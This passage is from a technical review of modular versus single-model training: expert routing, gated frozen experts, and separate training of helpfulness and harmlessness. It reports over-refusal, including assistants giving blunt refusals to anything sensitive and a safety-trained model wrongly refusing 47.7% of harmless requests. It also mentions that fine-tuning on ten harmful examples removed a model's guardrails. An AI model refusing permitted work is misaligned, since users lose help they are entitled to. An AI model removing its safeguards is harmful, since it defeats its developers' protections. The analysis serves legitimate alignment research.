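where hᵢ is the gradient before this multiplication. Suppose A gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 to experts 1 and 2. If B uses only experts 3 and 4, every term is zero. If B gives weights of 0.5 each to experts 2 and 3, only expert 2 can cause conflict, and its term is multiplied by 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which trains one system to plan in many tasks, found less gradient conflict in a layer of experts than in a single network, and less still when the tasks' routing overlapped less. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also routes whole tasks to experts for this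 reason.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, instead train the router to group examples with similar gradients. If gₘ is now the gradient from a small group of examples m, pₘₖ is the probability of sending that group to expert k, and dₖ is the expert's total load, the router tries to increase

Σₖ |Σₘ pₘₖ gₘ|² / dₖ.

Gradients that point in similar directions add up to a long vector, while opposing gradients cancel. Suppose three gradients have length 1, the inner product of the first two is 0.9, and the other two inner products are 0.2. Putting the first two in one expert and the third in another scores 2.9, while the other two pairings each score 2.2. An earlier method, STGC, only discourages assignments in which a gradient opposes the average of its expert's gradients. It would not distinguish between these groupings, because no gradients oppose each other.

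The main test added eight small trainable experts to two language models whose other parameters stayed frozen. It used five mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. In the table, an expert counts as "well used" if it gets at least half the load it would get under an equal split. "Task purity" is the share of an expert's gradient that comes from its main task, measured by gradient length.

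| Training method | Accuracy | Well-used experts | Task purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.93% | 52% | 44% |
| CAGrad | 76.25% | 53% | 44% |
| Standard load balancing | 75.73% | 75% | 44% |
| STGC | 74.38% | 97% | 42% |
| Gradient-aligned routing | 77.02% | 62% | 56% |

Load balancing spread the work more evenly across the experts but hardly changed how well they separated the tasks. Gradient-aligned routing separated the tasks better and was about 1.1 points more accurate than training on the task loss alone.

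However, the gain from gradient-aligned routing may have little to do with conflict between tasks. When Li and colleagues trained models on one task at a time, with four experts instead of eight, the method still gained about 0.9 points. In another multi-task test, where the whole model was trained, CAGrad separated tasks more cleanly among the experts than gradient-aligned routing did but was 1.8 points less accurate. Grouping similar gradients seems to help training in general, and the separation of tasks may be a side effect.

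### One answer, one loss

Routing by task works only when something in the input distinguishes the tasks, as language tags do in translation. When an assistant answers a dangerous request, helpfulness and harmlessness apply to the same tokens, so the same experts must serve both objectives. Neither adding experts nor widening a dense network can remove that conflict.

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model also trains every expert on the same loss, whereas each module in the food-and-water agent learned from its own reward. If that loss is a weighted sum of objectives, the model still can't reach trade-offs that no choice of weights can produce.

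The experts also depend on parameters that every task trains. In Wael's model, about 40% of the parameters were outside the experts, mostly in the word embeddings. The router and the attention layers are shared too, so gradients can conflict there even if two tasks never use the same expert.

A mixture could still suffer less interference than a dense model that uses the same computation per token. But extra capacity alone might explain this, since Huang and colleagues found that larger dense networks also keep rare skills that smaller ones lose. The success of these models is therefore good evidence that sparse capacity helps, particularly for storing knowledge, but only indirect evidence that giving conflicting objectives separate parameters helps. More direct evidence has to come from systems whose experts learn from different data or objectives, such as experts trained separately and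 then frozen, or separate modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

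## When does a gate over separately trained experts beat one retrained model?

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model all learn from one shared loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) studies a design with much more separation. Each expert is a complete language model, trained separately on one domain, such as code or Wikipedia, and then frozen. A small gate learns to combine the experts. The alternative is to retrain one model on the pooled data. Each objective here is to predict one domain's text well.

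### A gate for the worst mixture

Let πₖ(x) be the probability that expert k gives to a whole text x. The gate reads the text and gives each expert a weight g(x, k), and the weights add up to 1. The combined model is

π_g(x) = Σ g(x, k) πₖ(x).

The probabilities of all possible texts must also add up to 1, but a gate that always picks the expert with the highest probability for each text can push the total above 1. Cortes and colleagues therefore constrain the total to equal 1.

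The error of a model π on a distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖π), the extra loss from predicting texts drawn from p with π instead of with p itself. Let pₖ be the distribution of texts in domain k, and let εₖ be expert k's error on it. If λₖ is the share of domain k in the test data, the test distribution is p_λ = Σ λₖpₖ. The gate is meant to minimise the error on the worst possible mixture, so nobody has to guess these shares in advance. During training, an adversary keeps raising the weight of whichever domain has the highest loss, a Lagrange multiplier penalises totals above 1, and the gate adapts to both.

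The main theorem proves that some gate satisfies, for every λ,

D(p_λ‖π_g) ≤ ln Σ exp(εₖ) − H − J_λ.

H measures how much the experts overlap. It is the uncertainty that remains about which expert produced a text once the text is known. J_λ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the weighted average of D(pₖ‖p_λ), and measures how different the domains are. It is 0 if the domains are identical and ln 2 (about 0.693) for two equally common domains that share no texts.

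Suppose there are two experts, each with an error of 0.1. The first term of the bound is then 0.793. If the experts are identical, H is 0.693 and J is 0, so the bound is 0.1. If the domains have no texts in common and the test data is split equally between them, H is 0 and J is 0.693, so the bound is again 0.1. But the worst mixture always consists of a single domain, where J is 0, so the bound for domains with no texts in common rises to 0.793. No gate can avoid at least 0.693 of this. A model's probabilities sum to 1, so it gives at least one of the two sets of texts a probability of half or less, and its error on that domain is at least ln 2, or 0.693. This contradicts the conclusion of Cortes and colleagues that the gate's worst-case error is no higher than the worst expert's.

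A second theorem covers linear families, which are sets of models closed under averaging. In such a family, the best model for the pooled data is exactly the average of the best models for the separate domains, weighted by λ, so gating and retraining give the same model. Word-frequency tables are an example. If "cat" makes up 10% of the words in one collection and 2% in another of the same size, averaging the tables gives 6%, and so does counting the words in the pooled collection. The paper also offers exponential families as an example, but the theorem fails for the best-known one, the bell curve. The average of two distant bell curves has two peaks, while a single bell curve fitted to the pooled data has one. Neural networks are not linear families either, so we can't use the theorem to decide which design is better for them.

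### The same floor applies to the gate

To explain why a single model should do worse, Cortes and colleagues use an identity:

Σ λₖD(pₖ‖π) = D(p_λ‖π) + J_λ.

The left side is the model's average error when each domain is scored separately, and D(p_λ‖π) is its error on the pooled data. Even a model that fits the pooled data perfectly therefore has an average domain error of J_λ, which the paper calls interference. J_λ appears with a minus sign in the gate's bound, so the paper concludes that the gate is guaranteed to beat the retrained model whenever every expert's error is smaller than J_λ.

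The two sides of that comparison are different quantities. The floor of J_λ is for the average domain error, while the gate's bound is for the error on pooled data. The identity holds for any distribution π, including π_g, so the gate's average domain error can't be below J_λ either. The example with two separate domains and expert errors of 0.1 gives these limits at equal weights:

| Error | One retrained model | Gate |
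|---|---|---|
| On the pooled data | At least 0 | At most 0.1 |
| Averaged over the domains | At least 0.693 | At most 0.793 |

On neither measure do the limits show that the gate wins. The guarantee comes from comparing the retrained model's 0.693 with the gate's 0.1.

Appendix D of the paper gives a lower bound on the retrained model's pooled error. If the model does no better on any domain than that domain's specialist, its pooled error is at least Σ λₖεₖ − J_λ. In the example, this bound is −0.593, which rules out nothing because an error can't be negative. The bound also falls as the domains become more different, so it can't show that diversity hurts a single model. Single models may still suffer from interference in practice, but the cause would have to be limited capacity or imperfect training, as in the earlier sections, and experiments would have to establish it.

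The paper's bound on generalisation relates the amount of data needed to the complexity of the small gate instead of the large experts. That is an advantage if the experts already exist, but the bound leaves out the data used to train them.

### Two contradictory counting rules

The cleanest experiment uses sequences of ten numbers between 0 and 99. Each sequence starts at a random number and goes up by one at each step in domain A or down by one in domain B, wrapping around at the ends. Cortes and colleagues say the two domains' gradients are directly opposed at every number, since 42 should lead to 43 in domain A and 41 in domain B.

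That is only true of a network whose only input is the current number. A network that also receives the previous number can tell 41, 42 from 43, 42, so their different correct continuations don't conflict. Only the second number is ambiguous. With equal shares of A and B, the loss on it is ln 2, and every later number is certain. The table leaves out the loss of ln 100 that every predictor has on the random first number.

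| Predictor | Cost of the ambiguity per sequence |
|---|---|
| Sees only the current number | 9 × 0.693 = 6.24 |
| Remembers earlier numbers | 0.693 |
| Gate with a total probability of 1 | 0.693 |
| Gate that always puts all its weight on the right expert | 0, but with a total probability of 2 |

The gate reads the finished sequence before it sets the weights, so the weights can depend on which rule applied. If the gate gives all the weight to the matching expert, each of the 100 rising and 100 falling sequences gets a probability of 1/100, and the probabilities sum to 2. To bring the sum back to 1 without favouring either domain, the gate has to give each expert a weight of one half for every sequence, so the best valid gate for this task doesn't route when the experts are perfect.

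In the experiment, the gate had a lower loss than single networks trained on equal shares of A and B at every test mixture. It also beat "oracle" networks, each trained from scratch on the mixture used to test it, when A made up between 30% and 70% of the data. The oracles had a lower loss at the extremes, where nearly all the data follows one rule. No model whose probabilities sum to 1 can have a lower loss than a perfect oracle, so the gate could beat the oracles only if they had not learned the task properly or if its own probabilities summed to more than 1.

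The unavoidable loss on the second number, −λ ln λ − (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ), has the same arched shape that the paper takes as a sign of interference in the oracles' loss curves. This loss is 0 when there is only one rule, 0.33 when the rarer rule makes up 10% of the data, and 0.69 when the two rules have equal shares.

Cortes and colleagues also trained a causal router, which is a fairer competitor because it uses only earlier numbers to set the experts' weights for the next one, and its total probability is always 1. They drew 5,000 sequences from the gated model, about 3% of which switched rules partway through, and trained the router to predict them. The router scored almost the same as the gate and clearly beat the larger of the single networks trained on equal shares. Since the router can't read ahead, the single network must have fallen well short of what was possible. They tested this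 router only on the counting task. They also argue that a causal router can always match the gate exactly, but they assume that the gate never changes the relative chances of one expert's possible continuations, and a gate that reads ahead can change them.

The single networks probably did badly because they had a harder function to learn in very little training. An expert only needs a lookup table from each number to the next. A single network has to compare the last two numbers, work out the direction and then apply the right table. The paper's single networks had one layer, two attention heads and a width of 16 or 20. The smaller had about as many parameters as the two experts together and the larger about 1.5 times as many, so they probably didn't fail for lack of parameters overall. Each expert trained on about 51,000 sequences, and the gate and the single networks on the combined 102,000.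 Every network got 800 updates, so the two experts and the gate got 2,400 between them, three times as many as a single network. If the listed batch size of 64 applied to the single networks, they saw only half of their data. A second layer or longer training might have closed the gap, and neither would be hard to test.

The adversary quickly converged to equal weights for A and B, the same mixture the single networks trained on, so the domains' weights don't explain the result.

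When the researchers replaced half or three-quarters of domain A's data with data from B, the gate still led on most test mixtures. The oracles again outperformed it when nearly all the test data came from B.

### Wikipedia, code and web pages

The second set of experiments used real text from Wikipedia, source code in more than 30 programming languages, and educational web pages. Three small experts each trained on about 10 million tokens from one domain (80,000 sequences of 128 tokens). The single retrained model and the gate each trained on all 31 million tokens. Another baseline was a standard mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch on equal shares of the three domains. All three systems had about 20 million parameters. The table gives the loss per token over five runs, with standard deviations.

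| Model | Different random seeds | Different training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gate over frozen experts | 4.994 ± 0.013 | 5.087 ± 0.141 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 5.080 ± 0.009 | 5.245 ± 0.269 |
| Retrained model | 5.133 ± 0.010 | 5.306 ± 0.257 |

The gate's lead was much larger than the variation between seeds. When the training data also changed, the variation was larger than the lead, mostly because code files differ so much from one another.

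The gate doesn't seem to have won by using more computation. At the stated sizes, one training pass takes about three times as much arithmetic for the retrained model as for the three experts combined, because the retrained model is three times as large as each expert and processes all the text, while each expert processes only part of it. Training the gate also requires running every expert on all the text, but the modular system's total is still only about two-thirds of the retrained model's. In use, both designs run about 20 million parameters on every token.

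However, the listed sizes are inconsistent. The models used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At the experts' listed width of 256, the word embeddings alone would take 12.9 million parameters, twice the 6.5 million that the paper gives for a whole expert. The three experts together had about twice as many parameters as the retrained model if the width is right, but they must have been much narrower if the parameter count is right instead.

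Reading the whole text first gives the gate almost no advantage here. Its weights can't exceed 1, so π_g(x) is at most the sum of the three experts' probabilities, which is three times their plain average. That average is a valid model whose probabilities sum to 1, so the gate's loss can be lower than the average's by at most ln 3 per text, or about 0.009 per token over 128 tokens. By comparison, the gate's loss is 0.139 per token lower than the retrained model's.

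The same argument shows that the gate was hardly needed. Averaging the probabilities that the experts assign to whole texts, with equal weights and no further training, would have given a loss of at most about 5.003, still better than both baselines. Such an average gives more weight in each prediction to the experts that have predicted the text better so far. If one expert's loss is lower than another's by 0.5 per token, then after 20 tokens its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the other's, and it almost completely determines the next prediction. So neither the learned routing nor the worst-case objective can account for much of the lead, which must come mainly from the experts themselves or from averaging several models.

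Averaging may well matter. The experts' own losses, presumably each on its own domain, were 5.122 for Wikipedia, 4.722 for code and 5.623 for web pages. Their average is 5.156, slightly worse than the retrained model's loss. If all the models were tested on the same texts, sending each text to its own domain's expert would have done worse than the retrained model, and the gate's gain must come from texts that another domain's expert predicted better. A useful control would be to train three models on random thirds of the pooled data and average those.

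Cortes and colleagues also varied the test mixture, giving the three domains shares of one half, one third and one sixth in every possible order. The gate had a lower loss than the retrained model in all six cases, by 0.098 to 0.181. A model's loss on a mixture is the weighted average of its losses on the domains, so the gate's six losses should average 4.994, its loss at equal shares, but they average 5.090. The tests probably used different samples of text, which would make the differences between models more reliable than the losses themselves.

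The largest run compared a single model of 4.9 billion parameters with three experts of about 1.6 billion each, joined by a gate of only 2.5 million, so the total sizes matched. The gated system reached a loss of 4.734, against 4.829 for the single model. The paper gives no token count for this run, but the losses suggest that training was very short. A loss of 4.734 corresponds to choosing among about 114 equally likely tokens, compared with 148 for the 20-million-parameter gated system, so making the system more than 200 times larger helped surprisingly little. A model that has barely begun to learn may benefit from narrow data in ways that disappear later in training. Despite its scale, the result is therefore weak evidence about language models trained to normal standards.

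Cortes and colleagues also describe a case where retraining should work better than a gate. Suppose one expert was trained only on texts about cats and another only on texts about dogs, and the new data includes texts that compare the two. A retrained model can learn how comparisons work. The gate can only mix the two experts, and neither was trained on comparisons.

### Experts that become part of one network

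Two other projects trained 7-billion-parameter models for much longer and combined the experts inside the network instead of averaging whole models. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama-2 7B, one on 201 billion tokens of mathematical text, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward layers of these three models and the original as four experts, averaged the other parameters, added a router and trained the whole network on 80 billion more tokens from all the domains.

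The separate models had lost general knowledge when they were specialised. On TriviaQA, which tests such knowledge, the original scored 58.5, the mathematics model 37.1 and the code model 29.9. The merged model recovered this knowledge and kept most of the new skills. It averaged 47.9 over all the benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data, but it used 11.1 billion parameters per token and the dense model used 6.7 billion. A version that used only one expert per token, matching the dense model's active parameters, scored 47.3, though it still had the total parameters of a much larger network.

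A jointly trained network of the same kind is therefore a better comparison than the dense model for testing whether separate training helps. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built one by copying the original's feed-forward layers four times and training everything together from the start. With the same data, this network scored 46.3. With slightly more computing time than the separately trained system (1,007 GPU-days against 926), it scored 47.3, which was 0.6 points behind. Nearly all of that lead came from code. The separately trained system processed more than twice as much text in that time because its copies don't need to communicate while they train, so much of its advantage may come from speed.

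Once trained, the experts needed little further adjustment. In a shorter test, freezing them after the merger and training only the rest of the network gave an average of 34.7, the same as training everything. Branch-Train-Merge, an older method that combines the experts without any joint training, worked less well. It keeps the models whole and averages the outputs of those whose training data best matches the input. It scored 43.4, below the dense model, although it was also not trained on the last 80 billion tokens.

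*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) combines experts without pooling their training data. It is meant for organisations that can't share their data, such as hospitals. Each data owner starts from the same public model, adds a second copy of its feed-forward layers, and trains that copy and one row of the router on private data, with everything else frozen. Because every expert trains alongside the same frozen original, the experts can work together even though they never trained together. To merge them, a developer puts the experts side by side and stacks their router rows, and can then tune the router on public texts that resemble the private ones.

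In a test with four experts, for general text, mathematics, code and educational text, the merged model averaged 47.8 and the public model 36.9. Without router tuning, the merged model averaged 46.7, but this fell to 38.8 when the experts trained without the common reference point. A standard mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same training computation, which was enough to process only half as much text. It scored 51.5 with the same text and twice the computation.

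| Separately trained system | Jointly trained rival | Scores | What they had in common | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | Dense model | 47.9 to 44.5 | Data | Merged model has more total and active parameters |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Mixture of experts | 47.9 to 46.3 | Data and architecture | Computation |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Mixture of experts | 47.9 to 47.3 | Architecture and roughly computation | Rival saw less than half as much text |
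| FlexOlmo | Mixture of experts | 47.8 to 46.3 | Computation | Rival saw half as much text |
| FlexOlmo | Mixture of experts | 47.8 to 51.5 | Data | Rival used twice the computation |

Separate training did slightly better in both comparisons where training computation was about equal. When the amount of text was equal, it did better in one comparison and worse in the other. One difference is that Branch-Train-MiX ends with joint training on all the data, while FlexOlmo's experts never train on each other's domains. The 1.5-point lead in the FlexOlmo test is small for a test with only 100 questions per subtask, and it didn't hold for every skill. On code, the merged model scored 17.3, below the code expert alone (22.4) and the joint model with equal computation (22.2).

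In a larger test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The merged model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-2 7B, a dense model trained further from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. But the merged model takes 2.5 times as much computation per answer, so this comparison doesn't show whether a larger dense model would have done as well.

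The FlexOlmo design also lets a developer withdraw one owner's data after training by removing that owner's expert. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. A jointly trained model has no comparable way to withdraw one owner's data. If the owners refuse to pool their data, nobody can train the joint model that scored 51.5, and the realistic alternative is the public model, which scored 36.9.

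## Should helpfulness and harmlessness be trained into one language model or into separate parts?

FlexOlmo's data owners could divide their experts by kind of text. Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to separate because both apply to the same answer. Developers usually train both into one model, but researchers have tried keeping the scores, training runs or some parameters separate.

### Two sets of judgements in one model

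Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the two aims apart when they collected data, then combined them. People chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which then counted as the worse one. A preference model learned from both sets of choices to give every answer a score r. The estimated chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

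1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to give answers with high scores.

Preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of judgements do conflict. A preference model trained on both could still learn when to favour help and when to favour a polite refusal. Larger preference models did better on both aims at once and depended less on the mix of the two kinds of data. The request often shows which standard applies, much as a language tag does in translation.

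Early versions of Bai and colleagues' assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. They think they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. "I can't answer that" probably earns a high harmlessness score, and a model only has to recognise harmful requests to use it. People had also picked out the worse answers, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. A separate harmlessness module trained on the same data would probably have learned the same blunt refusals.

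### The alignment tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this alignment tax as

Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model afterwards. Bai and colleagues found a severe tax in small models. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters instead improved on tests without worked examples, and did as well as before on tests with them. They caution that the feedback data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

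Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can lose much more ability from safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, with no reasoning data mixed in. One set of examples had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

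| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. An automated moderation model judged the harm. The short-refusal examples came from the same family of data as the test questions, so the 0.8% may look better than it would on other questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

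Safety training may harm reasoning less when the examples resemble the model's own writing. Training on SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model, lowered the science test score of a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only about one point. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before it was trained on them. They kept the original wherever the rewrite ran too long or commented on its instructions. Average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after training on the original short refusals and 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting slightly lowered the average safety score, from 99.5% to 96.3%. With another dataset, rewriting raised reasoning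 accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3% and left safety unchanged.

Developers can also mix reasoning problems into the safety training. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this and also removed any part of the safety gradient that opposed the reasoning gradient, a one-sided version of the gradient surgery described earlier. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while general ability fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. The next table shows the two remedies separately.

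| Version | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Both remedies | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without the gradient step | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Without mixed data | 90.6 | 30.1 |

Both remedies helped, but coding scores still fell by six points, which isn't visible in the overall average. The safety scores in the main results match those of a version that wrongly refused 47.7% of harmless test requests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered the wrongful refusal rate to 22.3% but slightly reduced safety. GPT-4o assigned the safety rewards during training, and a separate classifier scored most of the safety tests.

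These results suggest that much of the alignment tax comes from unfamiliar wording and from training on safety alone. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) notes that OpenAI greatly reduced the tax in InstructGPT by mixing in ordinary pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds alignment data during pretraining and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. Neither remedy needs a second model. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

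Canale also measured how much computation it took to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to reach fixed safety targets. For reducing risky stated dispositions, the computation grew roughly as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would need about nine times as much. For correcting false answers, the computation hardly changed with model size. But the growth was steeper among the larger models, and the result for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was inconclusive.

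### Separate scores for one assistant

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the two aims separate for longer than Bai and colleagues' method does. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm. It then trains one assistant to maximise reward while keeping average cost below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the balance.

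Safe RLHF uses its two scoring models only during training. Afterwards, a single network produces the answers, so the method has separate objectives but no separate modules or arbiter. Any advantage over a weighted reward must come from the constraint or from clearer scores. A fair baseline would be a same-size assistant trained with the same two scoring models and a well-chosen fixed weight on each.

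### Separate copies with averaged weights

*Rewarded soups* (2023) separates the training runs instead. Developers fine-tune several copies of one model, each on a different reward, and then average their parameters:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ,

where θᵢ holds the parameters of copy i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The result is one model of the original size, with no router. A developer can choose a different balance of aims by changing the weights, without any further training.

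Separate copies of a model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness can't interfere with each other during training, but the conflict can return when a developer averages them. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0, helpfulness training raises it to 1.3, and harmlessness training lowers it to 0.9. The average is 1.1, so two-thirds of the change from helpfulness training is lost. Later methods try to preserve more of each copy's changes.

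In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) came closest to a matched test. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on preference data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For merging, they trained five copies on differently labelled parts of the data. For mixing, they trained one model on data from the whole pool, with three ways of choosing or weighting the examples. Their own merging method, RESM, uses singular value decomposition to write the change in a layer's weights as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. RESM keeps the strongest patterns, makes those from different copies perpendicular to each other and adds them to the original model.

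The table gives the average relative improvement across the three aims.

| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Rewarded Soup | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| RESM | 14.97% | 3.36% |

Simple averaging scored below the best mixture on both models, and RESM scored above it on both. But the harmlessness score averages a safety test and an over-refusal test. On Llama-3, RESM raised the over-refusal score, where higher is better, from 27.0 to 69.3, while the safety score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. The best mixture scored 50.1 on over-refusal and 92.1 on safety. Most of RESM's lead on Llama-3 therefore came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the mixture was slightly safer. RESM's advantage is clearer on Mistral, where it beat the mixture on both tests, though its honesty score fell slightly below the original model's.

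The single-model baseline has the right size and draws on the same data, but three data mixtures are far from a full search. Training Llama-3 only on the datasets labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness gave a gain of 9.68%, more than two of the three mixtures achieved, so the choice of data clearly mattered. A better mixture might have closed some of the remaining gap.

Merging can also reduce the alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of remedies in which merging worked best but still left a slight loss of ability.

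### Adapters and a router

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. In *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025) trained one adapter each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty on Llama-2-7B. In their system, TrinityX, the adapters share the base model's knowledge but stay separate when the model is in use. A learned router combines their outputs before the model produces each word. It takes a weighted sum, as in a mixture-of-experts layer, but also multiplies each output by a fixed importance weight.

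Kashyap and colleagues compared TrinityX with H³Fusion, an earlier system that also combines separately aligned models through experts.

| System | Helpfulness win rate | Unsafe answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| H³Fusion | 80.0% | 28.8% | 41.7% |
| TrinityX | 96.8% | 30.0% | 98.7% |

TrinityX was much better on two aims and slightly worse on safety. Its combined score adds the results for those two aims and subtracts the rate of unsafe answers, so large gains on them can hide a loss of safety. The routed model was also less safe than its safest part, a version fine-tuned for honesty alone, which gave unsafe answers only 2.1% of the time.

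None of the main baselines is a single model trained on a tuned mixture of the three datasets. In an ablation, ordinary fine-tuning without the routed experts had a combined score of 46.8, and adapters with basic routing had 48.4. This gap is much smaller than the one between TrinityX and H³Fusion. With all the routing losses on, ordinary fine-tuning scored 50.5 and the adapters 48.8, so the adapters lowered the average. The accompanying text swaps the two truthfulness scores in this comparison, which gives the adapters the higher one.

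Automated judges supplied all three scores: GPT-4o for helpfulness, a moderation model for harm and another trained judge for honesty. The description of the experts is also puzzling, because their listed input is 500 word-frequency features, while the layers they are supposed to modify work with 4,096 numbers per token. The results are therefore weak evidence for routing between adapters, although the design is reasonable.

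### Updates in separate directions

OrthAlign gives each aim its own directions of change within one set of parameters. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, train a model for harmlessness first and use singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in the resulting weight changes. They then train for helpfulness using only the remaining directions. If the columns of U are the directions still available, the permitted update is

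UUᵀg,

where g is the new gradient.

Suppose a layer has two directions and harmlessness training used the first. OrthAlign changes a helpfulness gradient of (−3, 4) to (0, 4), so the update doesn't affect the first direction. It also changes (3, 4) to (0, 4), even though the first component points the same way as the earlier training. PCGrad would keep that component because it only changes gradients that conflict. OrthAlign therefore protects what the model has already learned but gives up some possible transfer between helpfulness and harmlessness.

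The algorithm decides how many directions to release by artificially strengthening the weakest ones and measuring how far the model's preference for its safe training answers drops. It releases as many as it can while keeping, by default, at least two-thirds of the original preference score. That score comes from the model's own training reward, so the method can protect only the kind of safety that this reward measures.

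Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that later updates do limited damage. The proof assumes that the safety score curves upwards in every direction, which would mean that a permitted update could never lower safety. But after successful safety training, the model should be near a peak of the score, where small steps in any direction lower it. With the sign of the curvature reversed, the same algebra would limit the damage, but only if the strongest directions in the weight changes are also the ones that safety depends on.

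The experiments are more persuasive. The table shows results for a version of Llama-3, where a classifier judged harmlessness and a prompted language model judged helpfulness.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Both, with ordinary preference training | 66.5% | 72.3% |
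| Separate copies, averaged | 56.3% | 63.3% |
| KnOTS, a later merging method | 85.5% | 59.7% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness first | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness first | 92.7% | 61.9% |

When harmlessness was trained first, OrthAlign kept about 95% of the gain from harmlessness-only training and 78% of the gain from helpfulness-only training. Reversing the order lowered helpfulness by nine points. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to training order because the averages are similar, but a user would notice the difference between the two assistants.

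The finished system is a single network of ordinary size, with no router or other arbiter. The ordinary baseline is trained on one aim after the other, which makes forgetting likely, and the other methods use equal weights. The tests don't include a model trained on a well-tuned mix of both kinds of data. They also don't measure refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of the gain in harmlessness may come from excessive caution.

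### Judging harm takes the same knowledge

An assistant needs the same chemistry to answer someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and to recognise the danger when someone else asks how to make a poisonous gas at home. It also has to understand what each person wants. A harmlessness module without access to this knowledge would have to judge requests by alarming words, and might refuse the first request or miss a carefully worded version of the second.

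Experiments support sharing this knowledge. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognise many harmful requests and only needed to learn how to respond. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for assessing safety during reasoning, the model's score on a test of reasoning safety fell from 78.0 to 52.1. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that the three safest of its 32 main models were all reasoning models. That comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differ in training data and developer.

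The decision to refuse may still occupy a small part of the network. Canale's review cites work in which a single direction in the model's internal representation controlled refusal, and other work in which removing about 3% of the parameters broke safety but left the model largely as useful as before. This favours a design with shared knowledge and separate scores, adapters or update directions for the two aims. Concentrating refusal in a small part of the network also makes it easy to undo. In another study Canale cites, training on ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

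## When does a separate guard model beat built-in refusal?

Fine-tuning that removes an assistant's built-in refusal leaves a separate guard model intact. But a guard needs extra computation, and its false alarms add to the assistant's own refusals. Built-in refusal already handles most plainly worded harmful requests, so guards matter most against people who try to get around it.

### How a guard works

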